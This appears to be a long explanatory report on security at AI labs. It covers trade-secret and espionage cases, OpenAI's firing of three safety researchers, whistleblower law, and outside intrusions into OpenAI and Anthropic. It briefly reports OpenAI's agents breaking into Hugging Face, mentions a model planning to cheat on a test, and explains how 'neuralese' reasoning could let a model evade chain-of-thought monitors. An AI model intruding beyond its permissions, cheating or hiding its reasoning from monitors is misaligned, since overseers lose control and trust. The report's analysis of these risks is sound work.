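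His lawyers say that he booked the flight before the investigation, that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government, and that he gave investigators access to his phone. In a motion described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), they also argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors responded by pointing to the audio files, many of which, they say, contain discussions of what "may be" trade secrets, a claim that falls short of a theft charge.

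Since then, the dispute has been over whether to keep Alfozan in custody. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse denied him bail in October, after the Saudi consulate had offered to pay it, finding a "significant" risk that he would flee. In November Chhabria, the judge from Ding's trial, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail if the government had no evidence for a more serious charge. According to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), Tse released him that month on a $1 million bond, with Alfozan to pay half and three friends to guarantee the rest. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gives 3 December as the hearing date.

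### What an internal search tool changes

Alfozan could not book the conference room, but he allegedly learned about it through software that OpenAI gave its staff. Prosecutors say he asked a "productivity tool" about building addresses, meeting room sizes, calendars, the whereabouts of senior staff, and meetings with outside partners. NDTV reports that in a later filing, prosecutors said he had used an AI tool for employees to find documents on executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to work out which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers.

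A typical tool of this kind searches an index of the company's documents, calendars and messages. When an employee types a question, the software finds passages that seem relevant, removes those the employee isn't permitted to open, and gives the rest to a model, which writes an answer. If the filter works, the tool doesn't change what anyone is permitted to open.

But file permissions rely partly on information being inconvenient to combine. A company may let all staff see the room list and most calendars so that they can arrange meetings, and leave a note about an executive's trip in a folder that half the company can open. An administrator approved each of these separately, and each looks harmless. Together, they can show when the chief executive will be in a particular room with a foreign minister, and a permission system that checks one document at a time has no rule against combining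 them. Someone could always have done this by hand, but a search tool, like an agent reading OpenAI's monorepo, removes most of the effort.

The danger is greater if the tool reads files through its own service account, which can open nearly everything. It then relies on a separate copy of the permission lists to decide what each user may see. If that copy is a week old, someone who left a project on Monday can still get answers from the project's files on Friday. A reviewer who checks the permissions on the original folder won't notice this extra access.

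Search tools also help investigators, because a typed question shows what an engineer wanted to know, while opening a calendar leaves only a routine log entry. In the Alfozan case, though, published accounts describe the questions as evidence gathered after the sweep. Software could flag such questions as staff ask them, but it would raise many false alarms, since an assistant preparing a legitimate trip to Riyadh would ask much the same things.

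### xAI's suits over departing staff

Ding and Alfozan both drew the FBI's attention, but disputes over staff who move between American labs more often go to the civil courts. xAI has brought the best-known of these cases. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok model and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that in July Li copied confidential files to a personal system and tried to hide it, around the time he sold about $7 million of company stock. It says it found the copying in August, when it reviewed its security logs after he resigned, and that he then admitted taking files. In early September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, to prevent possible harm while the case continued. She had not found that he stole anything.

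Later that month xAI sued OpenAI too. It alleged that OpenAI was hiring xAI staff to get Grok's source code and xAI's methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI called the suit harassment by Elon Musk, xAI's founder, who was already fighting OpenAI in court over its change from a nonprofit. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new version. At that stage a judge decides whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it had happened. Lin objected that xAI had described what its former employees did but very little conduct by OpenAI itself, such as asking for the files or using them.

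The ruling therefore doesn't establish that xAI's secrets stayed at xAI. A company can hire someone without knowing that they improperly kept documents, and the former employer would find it very hard to learn what happened to those documents afterward. Courts also have to distinguish trade secrets from an employee's general skill. An engineer who has spent two years training models knows many methods that don't work, and she can't forget them when she leaves. California makes nearly all agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable, so a lab there usually can't stop her from moving directly to a rival. A trade-secret suit is one of the few ways the lab can try to protect its secrets.

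### How the cases compare

| | Linwei Ding | Abdulrahman Alfozan | Xuechen Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Convicted of trade-secret theft, acquitted of economic espionage | Charged with eavesdropping, pleads not guilty | Defendant in a civil suit, under a temporary order in September 2025 |
| Job | Data-centre software at Google | Product engineering at OpenAI | Engineering on xAI's Grok |
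| Access | Through his job | None to the room; staff access to the building and search tools | Through his job, by xAI's account |
| Duration | About a year | Throughout September 2026, prosecutors say | Late July 2025, xAI alleges |
| How the employer found out | An alert about later uploads, then news of his start-up | A physical search of the room | A review of logs after he resigned |

A complete list of who had permission to open which files would have done little to expose any of the three. Ding had authorized access, and it seems Li did too. Alfozan did not, but the recorder in his case required no file permissions. The employers needed to know about things their permission systems didn't cover, such as a second job or a device behind a television. Li is alleged to have copied files at a predictable time, shortly before he left for a competitor, and xAI says it found out within weeks.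 Google took far longer to catch Ding, who had given no notice.

These men are a poor sample of insiders who take secrets, because all of them allegedly left evidence for investigators to find. A researcher who memorises a training method and explains it to new colleagues leaves no upload or device behind. Ding might have escaped notice if he had stopped in April 2023 and kept quiet about his company. Court records therefore contain more long, clumsy or repeated thefts than short and careful ones.

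Employers and prosecutors narrow the sample further by choosing which cases to bring. A company that sues has to identify its secret to the court, if only under seal, show that it took reasonable precautions, and let its opponent's lawyers question its staff about those precautions. A lab with embarrassing access controls may prefer to let the employee leave quietly after signing a promise to delete the files. Suing makes more sense when the secret is valuable and the new employer is rich, and probably also when the two companies' leaders already dislike each other. Prosecutors have limited time, and a possible link to a foreign state makes a case more attractive to them. Nobody can work out from these records how often insiders take secrets or which labs are affected most.

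### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

The choice of cases also affects who looks like a spy. An American who takes files to an American rival will probably face a civil suit, if anything, and newspapers will treat it as a business story. If a Chinese or Saudi engineer does something similar, officials may describe it as an attack on national security. The Justice Department's statement on Alfozan quotes the director of national intelligence on protecting American technology from "foreign threats", although prosecutors could bring the same charge against anyone who hid a recorder. In November, the Reuters story carried by NDTV still mentioned Ding's conviction for stealing secrets "on behalf of China" but left out the August ruling that acquitted him of espionage.

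William Pernik, one of Alfozan's lawyers, argued that his client's nationality doesn't support the conclusions people were drawing from it, according to Exame's *Espionagem no ChatGPT* (2026). He has a point, but prosecutors also cite messages with officials and plane tickets that a Saudi military official allegedly bought for Alfozan's family, which would be relevant whatever his nationality. Ding's lawyers also raised the question of bias, claiming that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. Chhabria rejected that claim in June, according to Eslinger's *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (2026).

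From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" against economic espionage. Several of its cases against university scientists collapsed, and the department ended it after critics said that it encouraged suspicion of people of Chinese descent. Similar suspicion at AI labs could affect many researchers. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States.

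The companies have said little in public about this. OpenAI did not name Alfozan when it announced that it had found the recorder. In July 2024 Matt Knight, then its head of security, told the New York Times that the company needed the best people to work on its technology and had to manage the risks this brought. Leopold Aschenbrenner has said that someone from human resources called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. His account suggests that OpenAI had at least considered the danger of prejudice, even if the remark was a bad answer to a memo about weak security. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's hostile language about China was a large part of why he left.

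Some security specialists would reply that an employee's country of origin matters, because a government can threaten parents who live within its reach. This risk is real and gives labs a reason to help staff who come under such pressure. But an engineer who thinks her employer already distrusts her is less likely to report that an official from her home country has been asking about her work.

Screening by immigration status would also have missed both criminal defendants. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021 and Alfozan in 2020. American export rules restrict sharing some technology with foreign nationals inside the country, but they generally treat permanent residents like citizens. Other checks are more useful, and labs can apply them to everyone. For example, Google could have required every engineer with access to its chip designs to declare outside jobs, and compared the answers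 with public company records.

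## Dismissals for leaking and the right to speak out

Most suspected leaks never reach a court. An employer in California can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, so a lab can act on evidence that no judge will review. Outsiders learn only what the two sides choose to tell them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 is probably the best-documented case, but the main accusation against them is still secret.

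### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni specialised in monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes a reasoning model writes before it answers. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help read the logs, and Korbak says he and Greenblatt talked over OpenAI's Slack and over Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

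On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Within weeks OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating the leak. Security investigators called in several employees, including the three researchers, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones.

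According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the Signal messages that the three had exchanged with him. They found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. It confirmed the departures on 1 October, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

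An employee can refuse to unlock a personal phone, but refusing during a leak inquiry looks like guilt. Disappearing messages hurt both sides, because they remove evidence that might have implicated or cleared the employee. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and it protects old conversations if someone steals the phone. But OpenAI had a fair interest in keeping a record of what its staff told an outsider about a sensitive investigation. The company says it had not approved Signal, and that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

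### The reasons and the denials

The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and never told any of them in writing what information they had mishandled.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it |
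| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove the access, and opened a sensitive message by mistake |

All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues also deny being The Information's source. They argue they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

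OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 9 October its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. The leaders did not describe the breach, and they denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement.

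Korbak believes it did. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he had spent months warning colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, finds the reasons for the firings weak and suspects a pretext, partly because the reasons differed even though the meetings took place at the same time. The timing proves little, though, because a single search of several people's phones and accounts could easily turn up a different fault in each case, and a company would have practical reasons to act on all of them at once.

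OpenAI's accusation that the researchers "mishandled" information "outside established company procedures" is narrower than many people assumed. OpenAI did not say they gave secrets to a reporter. Its wording could cover discussing an approved subject on an unapproved app, or something much worse. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect the researchers' privacy or the secret itself, but announcing a serious breach without describing it has damaged their reputations in a way they can't answer. The researchers mention rumours about someone sharing a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never asked them about it.

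Even the subject of the information is unclear. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which would normally mean the systems that train and run models. The Journal reports that the suspected leak concerned the design of the models themselves. Outsiders have a much better safety argument for knowing about model design than about infrastructure.

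Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). No answer appears to have become public by early December.

### Wang's access to an executive's inbox

According to Wang, she had permission to access an executive's email for recruiting work. Nearly a year before her dismissal, when she no longer needed the access, she asked OpenAI to remove it. The IT department didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whose they were. In September she clicked on one of the executive's sensitive messages. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove the access, and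 shared the contents with nobody.

If that is right, it is a plain case of standing access that outlived its purpose, in one of the most sensitive places in a company. Wang knew about the access and had told the department that could remove it, so the case differs from the usual explanation, which is that nobody remembers the permission exists. The executive and the head of security may not have known, since a request to remove access looks routine and gives nobody a reason to alert them. A lab could easily fix this by making delegated access expire after a set period unless the owner of the inbox renews it.

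OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. This neither confirms nor denies that Wang asked for it to be removed. The company may have meant that she was allowed to have the access but that it objected to how she used it. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening the executive's email, but she describes one accidental click on a sensitive message. The mail system's logs would probably show how many of the executive's messages she opened, and dozens over several months would be hard to explain as accidents. But the log entry for any single message would look the same whether she misread the sender's line or was curious. With a merged inbox, she might also have opened some routine messages without noticing they weren't hers.

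OpenAI has published neither the request nor the logs, and one inbox can't show how often the company leaves old permissions in place. Permission lists don't show everything staff can open, and one of the few ways a security team can learn the rest is through reports from people who stumble on something they shouldn't have access to. OpenAI's research leaders promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but employees who believe Wang's version will doubt that promise, and the next person to open the wrong message may not report it.

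### How a company traces a leak

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. Staff gave it the text of a news article, and it searched internal documents, Slack and email for the same facts, then showed who had access to the places where it found them. No published account connects this tool with the September inquiry.

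Such a tool speeds up work that investigators would otherwise do by hand, but it will miss anyone whose access isn't in the company's records or who learned the secret in conversation. It may work best for a fact that appears in a single document with ten readers. If hundreds of people have discussed a new architecture for months, there are too many suspects, so investigators look for other signs, such as contact with an outsider.

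Those signs can mislead. Suppose 200 people opened a document, one of them leaked it, and the leaker uses disappearing messages with outsiders. If a quarter of the others do too, that is about 50 innocent people. Someone who uses disappearing messages with outsiders then has about a 1 in 50 chance of being the leaker, up from 1 in 200, which might justify a few more questions but not a dismissal. Safety researchers who work with outside groups will show such signs more often than most staff, because their jobs require those contacts.

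A company can also trace leaks by giving each reader a slightly different copy of a document. Eight places with two possible wordings each give 256 versions, so a published quotation that includes all eight identifies one reader's copy. The method fails if the source paraphrases. It also suits a strategy memo better than a description of a model, because engineers need the technical details to be correct.

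Labs also look for employees who profit from what they know. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as the date of a product launch. Some of these markets publicly record every bet under an account number, so an investigator can search for new accounts that bet heavily just before an announcement. An employee who bets on confidential information can hardly claim to be warning the public, so this case is easier to judge than the ones involving safety researchers. One case doesn't show that such betting is common at the labs.

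### Why architecture is secret and also matters for safety

The three researchers had been arguing inside OpenAI about the subject of The Information's story. Today's language models work through a fixed number of layers for each word they write, so reasoning that takes more successive steps than the model has layers must pass through written text. If a model had 100 layers and could complete one step in each, it would have to write something down at least nine times to solve a problem that needed 1,000 steps in sequence. A person or another program can read those notes and notice, for example, that the model is planning to cheat on a test.

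A different architecture could feed the model's internal numbers straight back into it instead of words. Researchers call this "neuralese". It is commercially attractive because words carry much less information. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a list of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 80,000. The model could then reason for much longer without writing anything a monitor could read. Written notes are an imperfect guide to what a model is doing, but losing them would remove one of the few monitoring methods that now work.

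An outsider needs to know something about the architecture to judge whether monitoring can work, and the same knowledge would be very valuable to a competitor. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the change, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. An agreement to avoid the change is awkward to negotiate because a company that argues strongly for an exception reveals to its rivals what it is building.

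OpenAI had the same difficulty with METR's investigation. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Both had a reasonable case. Anthropic also restricts what METR may learn or publish about architecture, though it gives METR nearly as much access as an employee.

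A lab could perhaps disclose the property that matters for safety and keep the design secret. It might tell an evaluator how many steps the model can take without writing anything, and let the evaluator check that number in a room that no files can leave. This could still help rivals if it became public, since a rival who learns that a method works can put money into finding it. But it reveals much less than the code would, and a lab that refuses to disclose even this is asking people to trust its monitoring without giving them a reason to.

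### Exit agreements and the 2024 open letter

Lab staff normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, which forbids them to disclose private information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is based only on public facts. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, and that those who refused could lose company shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

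Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had left in April without signing. He estimated that the shares he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and wrote that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. He may have signed them without reading closely. If so, a rule that frightened his staff into silence had been in force for a year or more without his knowledge. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements, but their original promises of confidentiality still applied.

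On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns except with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because those laws deal with illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks.

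According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), the signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism about risks, allow open criticism, and create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most contentious demand was that companies should not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that people should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily, and should use the anonymous channel first once it existed.

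OpenAI replied that it already gave staff ways to raise concerns, and that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, criticised the signatories for calling the company reckless but offering few details. Their confidentiality agreements would explain some of the missing detail, but also make it hard for readers to tell a serious warning from a vague one.

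The following month, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had illegally prohibited its employees from warning regulators, and five senators wrote to Altman about it, as Tomic (2024) reports in *Angus King Signs Onto Letter Probing OpenAI Over Safety Concerns*. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked the company about its whistleblower protections, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). These complaints had a stronger legal basis than the open letter, because a company may bar staff from talking to competitors but generally can't stop them from reporting a crime to the authorities.

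### Which reports the law protects

In 2025, California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI. It protects some of the labs' employees from retaliation, but only when they report certain dangers to certain people. Laws elsewhere set different limits on this protection.

| Law | Who is protected | Whom they may tell | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
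| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | The company's own channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Breaches of the AI Act, from August 2026 |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US, 2016) | Any individual | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected breach of the law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill, 2025) | Employees and contractors | Regulators, Congress or managers | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |

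SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, defining it as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, though tens of thousands of them rate the labs' models. The law also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

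The law covers only some complaints about information security. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes their measures for protecting unreleased model weights, so an employee in a covered job who tells the attorney general that the company ignores those measures should be protected. An employee who reports that half the company can read another team's training methods probably isn't, because the framework doesn't have to cover algorithmic secrets. The federal bill would fill this gap because it explicitly covers security lapses, but it does not appear to have become law.

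Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, applied California law to the OpenAI dismissals in a post that Nolan quotes. He wrote that the law protects people who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not yet have a view on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

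By his analysis, the three have one possible legal claim. Korbak and Balesni had raised concerns about monitoring inside OpenAI, and SB 53 can protect reports to a manager. If one of them sued under the law, they would have to show that they had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger and that their warnings contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for a legitimate reason. A lawsuit might also make public what the investigators found.

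European law gives people more freedom to speak out. Someone who reports a breach to the authorities may go public if they get no proper response, usually within three months. If the danger is imminent, a person may go public immediately. This should help a lab's staff in Dublin or Paris, but it probably wouldn't stop an American company from dismissing someone in San Francisco.

Anthropic may have weakened its reputation on this subject with a draft federal bill that it circulated in Congress. Wiblin says the draft would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. He doesn't discuss the whistleblower rules, but part of SB 53's protection is for employees who report breaches of such requirements, so it depends on the requirements remaining in force. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law.

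### Whether strict enforcement silences people

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is an interested party, and those colleagues are anonymous. But the fear would be reasonable whatever the three did. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI would say it supported open discussion whether or not it did, so its staff have to judge by what happens to people. They saw three prominent critics lose their jobs on the same day for reasons the company won't explain. A cautious employee will avoid everything the three are known to have done, including what was allowed.

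OpenAI's defence is that it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust". This has merit, because a lab that trusts its staff to keep secrets can let many of them read about unreleased models. If it expects leaks, it has to divide its projects and admit few people to each. Safety researchers would lose a lot from that, because they often need to examine other teams' work. A leak about architecture, whether or not it is punished, gives managers a reason to leave safety researchers out next time.

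Punishment supports that kind of trust only if people know what it is for. Employees who learn that a colleague was fired for sending a design document to a friend know not to do the same, but if they hear only that colleagues were fired over "sensitive information", they can't tell which conversations are safe. By Leopold Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI explained itself more fully when it dismissed him in 2024, and the explanation embarrassed the company. That gives OpenAI a motive to say less now, but it could still publish the clear rules for working with outside groups that the three researchers asked for, without discussing anyone's case.

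Strict enforcement may also punish the wrong people. Korbak and Balesni dealt with Greenblatt under their own names, partly on the company's Slack, so they were easy to find. Someone who tells a reporter a secret in person leaves much less evidence. Five people still complained about OpenAI's code in a Reuters story published in November, after the dismissals, although some of them may have spoken to Reuters earlier. If careful leakers carry on while open collaborators stop, the company loses useful criticism without protecting many more secrets.

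On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms make the rules clearer but stricter. Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), they may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees and must keep a record of formal conversations. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. thezvi adds that the assessors have no access to Slack.

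An employee in Korbak's position would now know which conversations the company allows, which is an improvement. But an employee who thinks the company is hiding a problem could tell the assessor only on the record, and only if the company had authorised them to talk. All three dismissed researchers consider the terms a retreat from Altman's September promise to give evaluators access like an employee's.

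In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and had limited the assessment to one part of a model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that this was only the initial access, that Meinke had misrepresented it, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

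## Break-ins reported by outside researchers

Apollo's researchers have to ask OpenAI for access, but other outsiders have broken into labs without asking. Their reports are the closest thing the public has to a test of effective access. An intruder who takes over an employee's account can open everything the employee can open with it, including files in other services that the employee connected to the account and then forgot. The intruder doesn't need to know what permissions are listed and may find a route that no administrator would think to look for.

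Many of these reports reach the labs through bug bounty programmes, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws, limits what they may test and pays them for what they find.

### Hacktron's route into OpenAI

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a small security start-up, got into OpenAI's monorepo, a shared repository for the code of many projects. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini describe the break-in under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). They first took control of OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another company's servers. A flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them into several employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They used one employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to the monorepo, which proved they could reach it. It was proposal number 1,186,742,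 and among so many it probably wouldn't have stood out. They say they avoided learning anything sensitive.

The forum accepted OpenAI logins, those logins also opened ChatGPT accounts, and employees could connect those accounts to the company's code. Each of these connections presumably had a sensible purpose, but nobody at OpenAI had given the forum permission to read the code. A reviewer checking the monorepo's permission list would have found the employee correctly listed, but no mention of the forum.

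The researchers proved that they could reach staff accounts and the monorepo. Their claims about Slack and email are inferences, because they didn't try to open either, and access would depend on what each employee had connected. Reports also differ on how many employees were affected. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that mentions only one employee's account, perhaps the one the researchers used to reach the monorepo.

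Much of the press coverage focused on the team's use of a rival's AI. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* explains that the team had a version of Anthropic's Claude with some restrictions relaxed for authorised security researchers. In *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, the commentator Trent (2026) argues that the headlines missed the point, since people chose the target, the forum ran outdated software and the sign-in flaw was OpenAI's own. He is right about the causes, but he may underrate the model's part. An older version of Claude had failed at the task that the new one completed. The whole effort took under 72 hours and, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), cost less than $3,000 in AI use. A flaw that only a rare specialist could once exploit is a bigger risk when three people can exploit it in days on a modest budget.

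### How OpenAI received the report

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers first contacted the company. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the company's weaknesses. "We just felt like they were angry at us," Pedhapati told the reporters. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the team $6,500.

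Stuckey had some reason to be annoyed. OpenAI's bounty rules put the forum off limits, and by the researchers' timeline, they entered the staff accounts after they had reported their findings. OpenAI also can't authorise strangers to attack a supplier's servers, and it told the team that the reward covered only the flaw on OpenAI's side. But an attacker would ignore these limits, and a researcher who followed them would probably not have found this route. The team's extra step also showed how serious the problem was. Without it, OpenAI might have treated the problem as a fault in another company's forum software.

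The reward was small by OpenAI's own standards. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025) reported that the company had raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. The Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, received even less, $500, for a bug it reported in September 2026. The bug would let someone who had compromised a user's device read all of that user's ChatGPT conversations. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, told Frenkel and colleagues that the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, and that they were all responsive. OpenAI fixed the bug.

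Hacktron's researchers had also messaged friends at OpenAI, so in both cases the researchers used personal contacts as well as the official channel. Someone without such contacts might wait longer for a response to an equally serious finding. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took immediate action on flaws raised by independent researchers, which fits the 14-hour fix much better than Wardle's experience.

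Some people who find security flaws publicize them without waiting for a fix. In July 2024 an engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, pointed out on X that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations unencrypted. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then encrypted them. Going public can get a company's attention quickly, but it also tells criminals about the flaw before users have the fix.

The larger rewards that OpenAI announced in November should help a little. They also cover medium- and high-severity flaws, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*. The top payment before bonuses is still $100,000, so the increase mostly benefits people whose findings are less than exceptional.

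### Cathedral's access to Anthropic

In early October 2026, Cathedral Systems, a months-old security company, told Anthropic that it had entered some of Anthropic's internal systems. The Washington Post made this public on 26 October. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Post's story, Cathedral's researchers first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's software directly. They then turned to the business programs that Anthropic, like many companies, uses for sales and administration. Cathedral's AI agents found a way in through these programs in less than 12 hours.

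The two companies give different accounts of what followed, as Inc. Russia and TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* report.

| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Cathedral reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, with contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners |
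| Cathedral's conduct | It kept its access to data to a minimum, as is normal in the industry | It broke the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did |
| Importance | Flaws in ordinary business software can compromise even advanced organisations | Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security |

Anthropic also said that Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. This is fairly reassuring, but the list omits employees' Slack messages. In a Reuters story carried by NDTV, Anthropic's spokesperson responded to Cathedral's claim about Slack channels containing sensitive model details by describing the customer and partner records, without confirming or denying the claim. This matters because Slack can hold algorithmic secrets, as it did in OpenAI's 2023 intrusion.

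Anthropic's complaint about disclosure is reasonable if accurate, because a company that doesn't know everything a tester did can't be sure it has closed every route or found everything the tester copied. Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the repairs, and said it had no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. Cathedral says it had already reached the data by then, and Anthropic hasn't said which activity its monitoring missed. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He considered them serious and said Anthropic could have handled outside software much better, though he also said connections to such software are a problem for every company.

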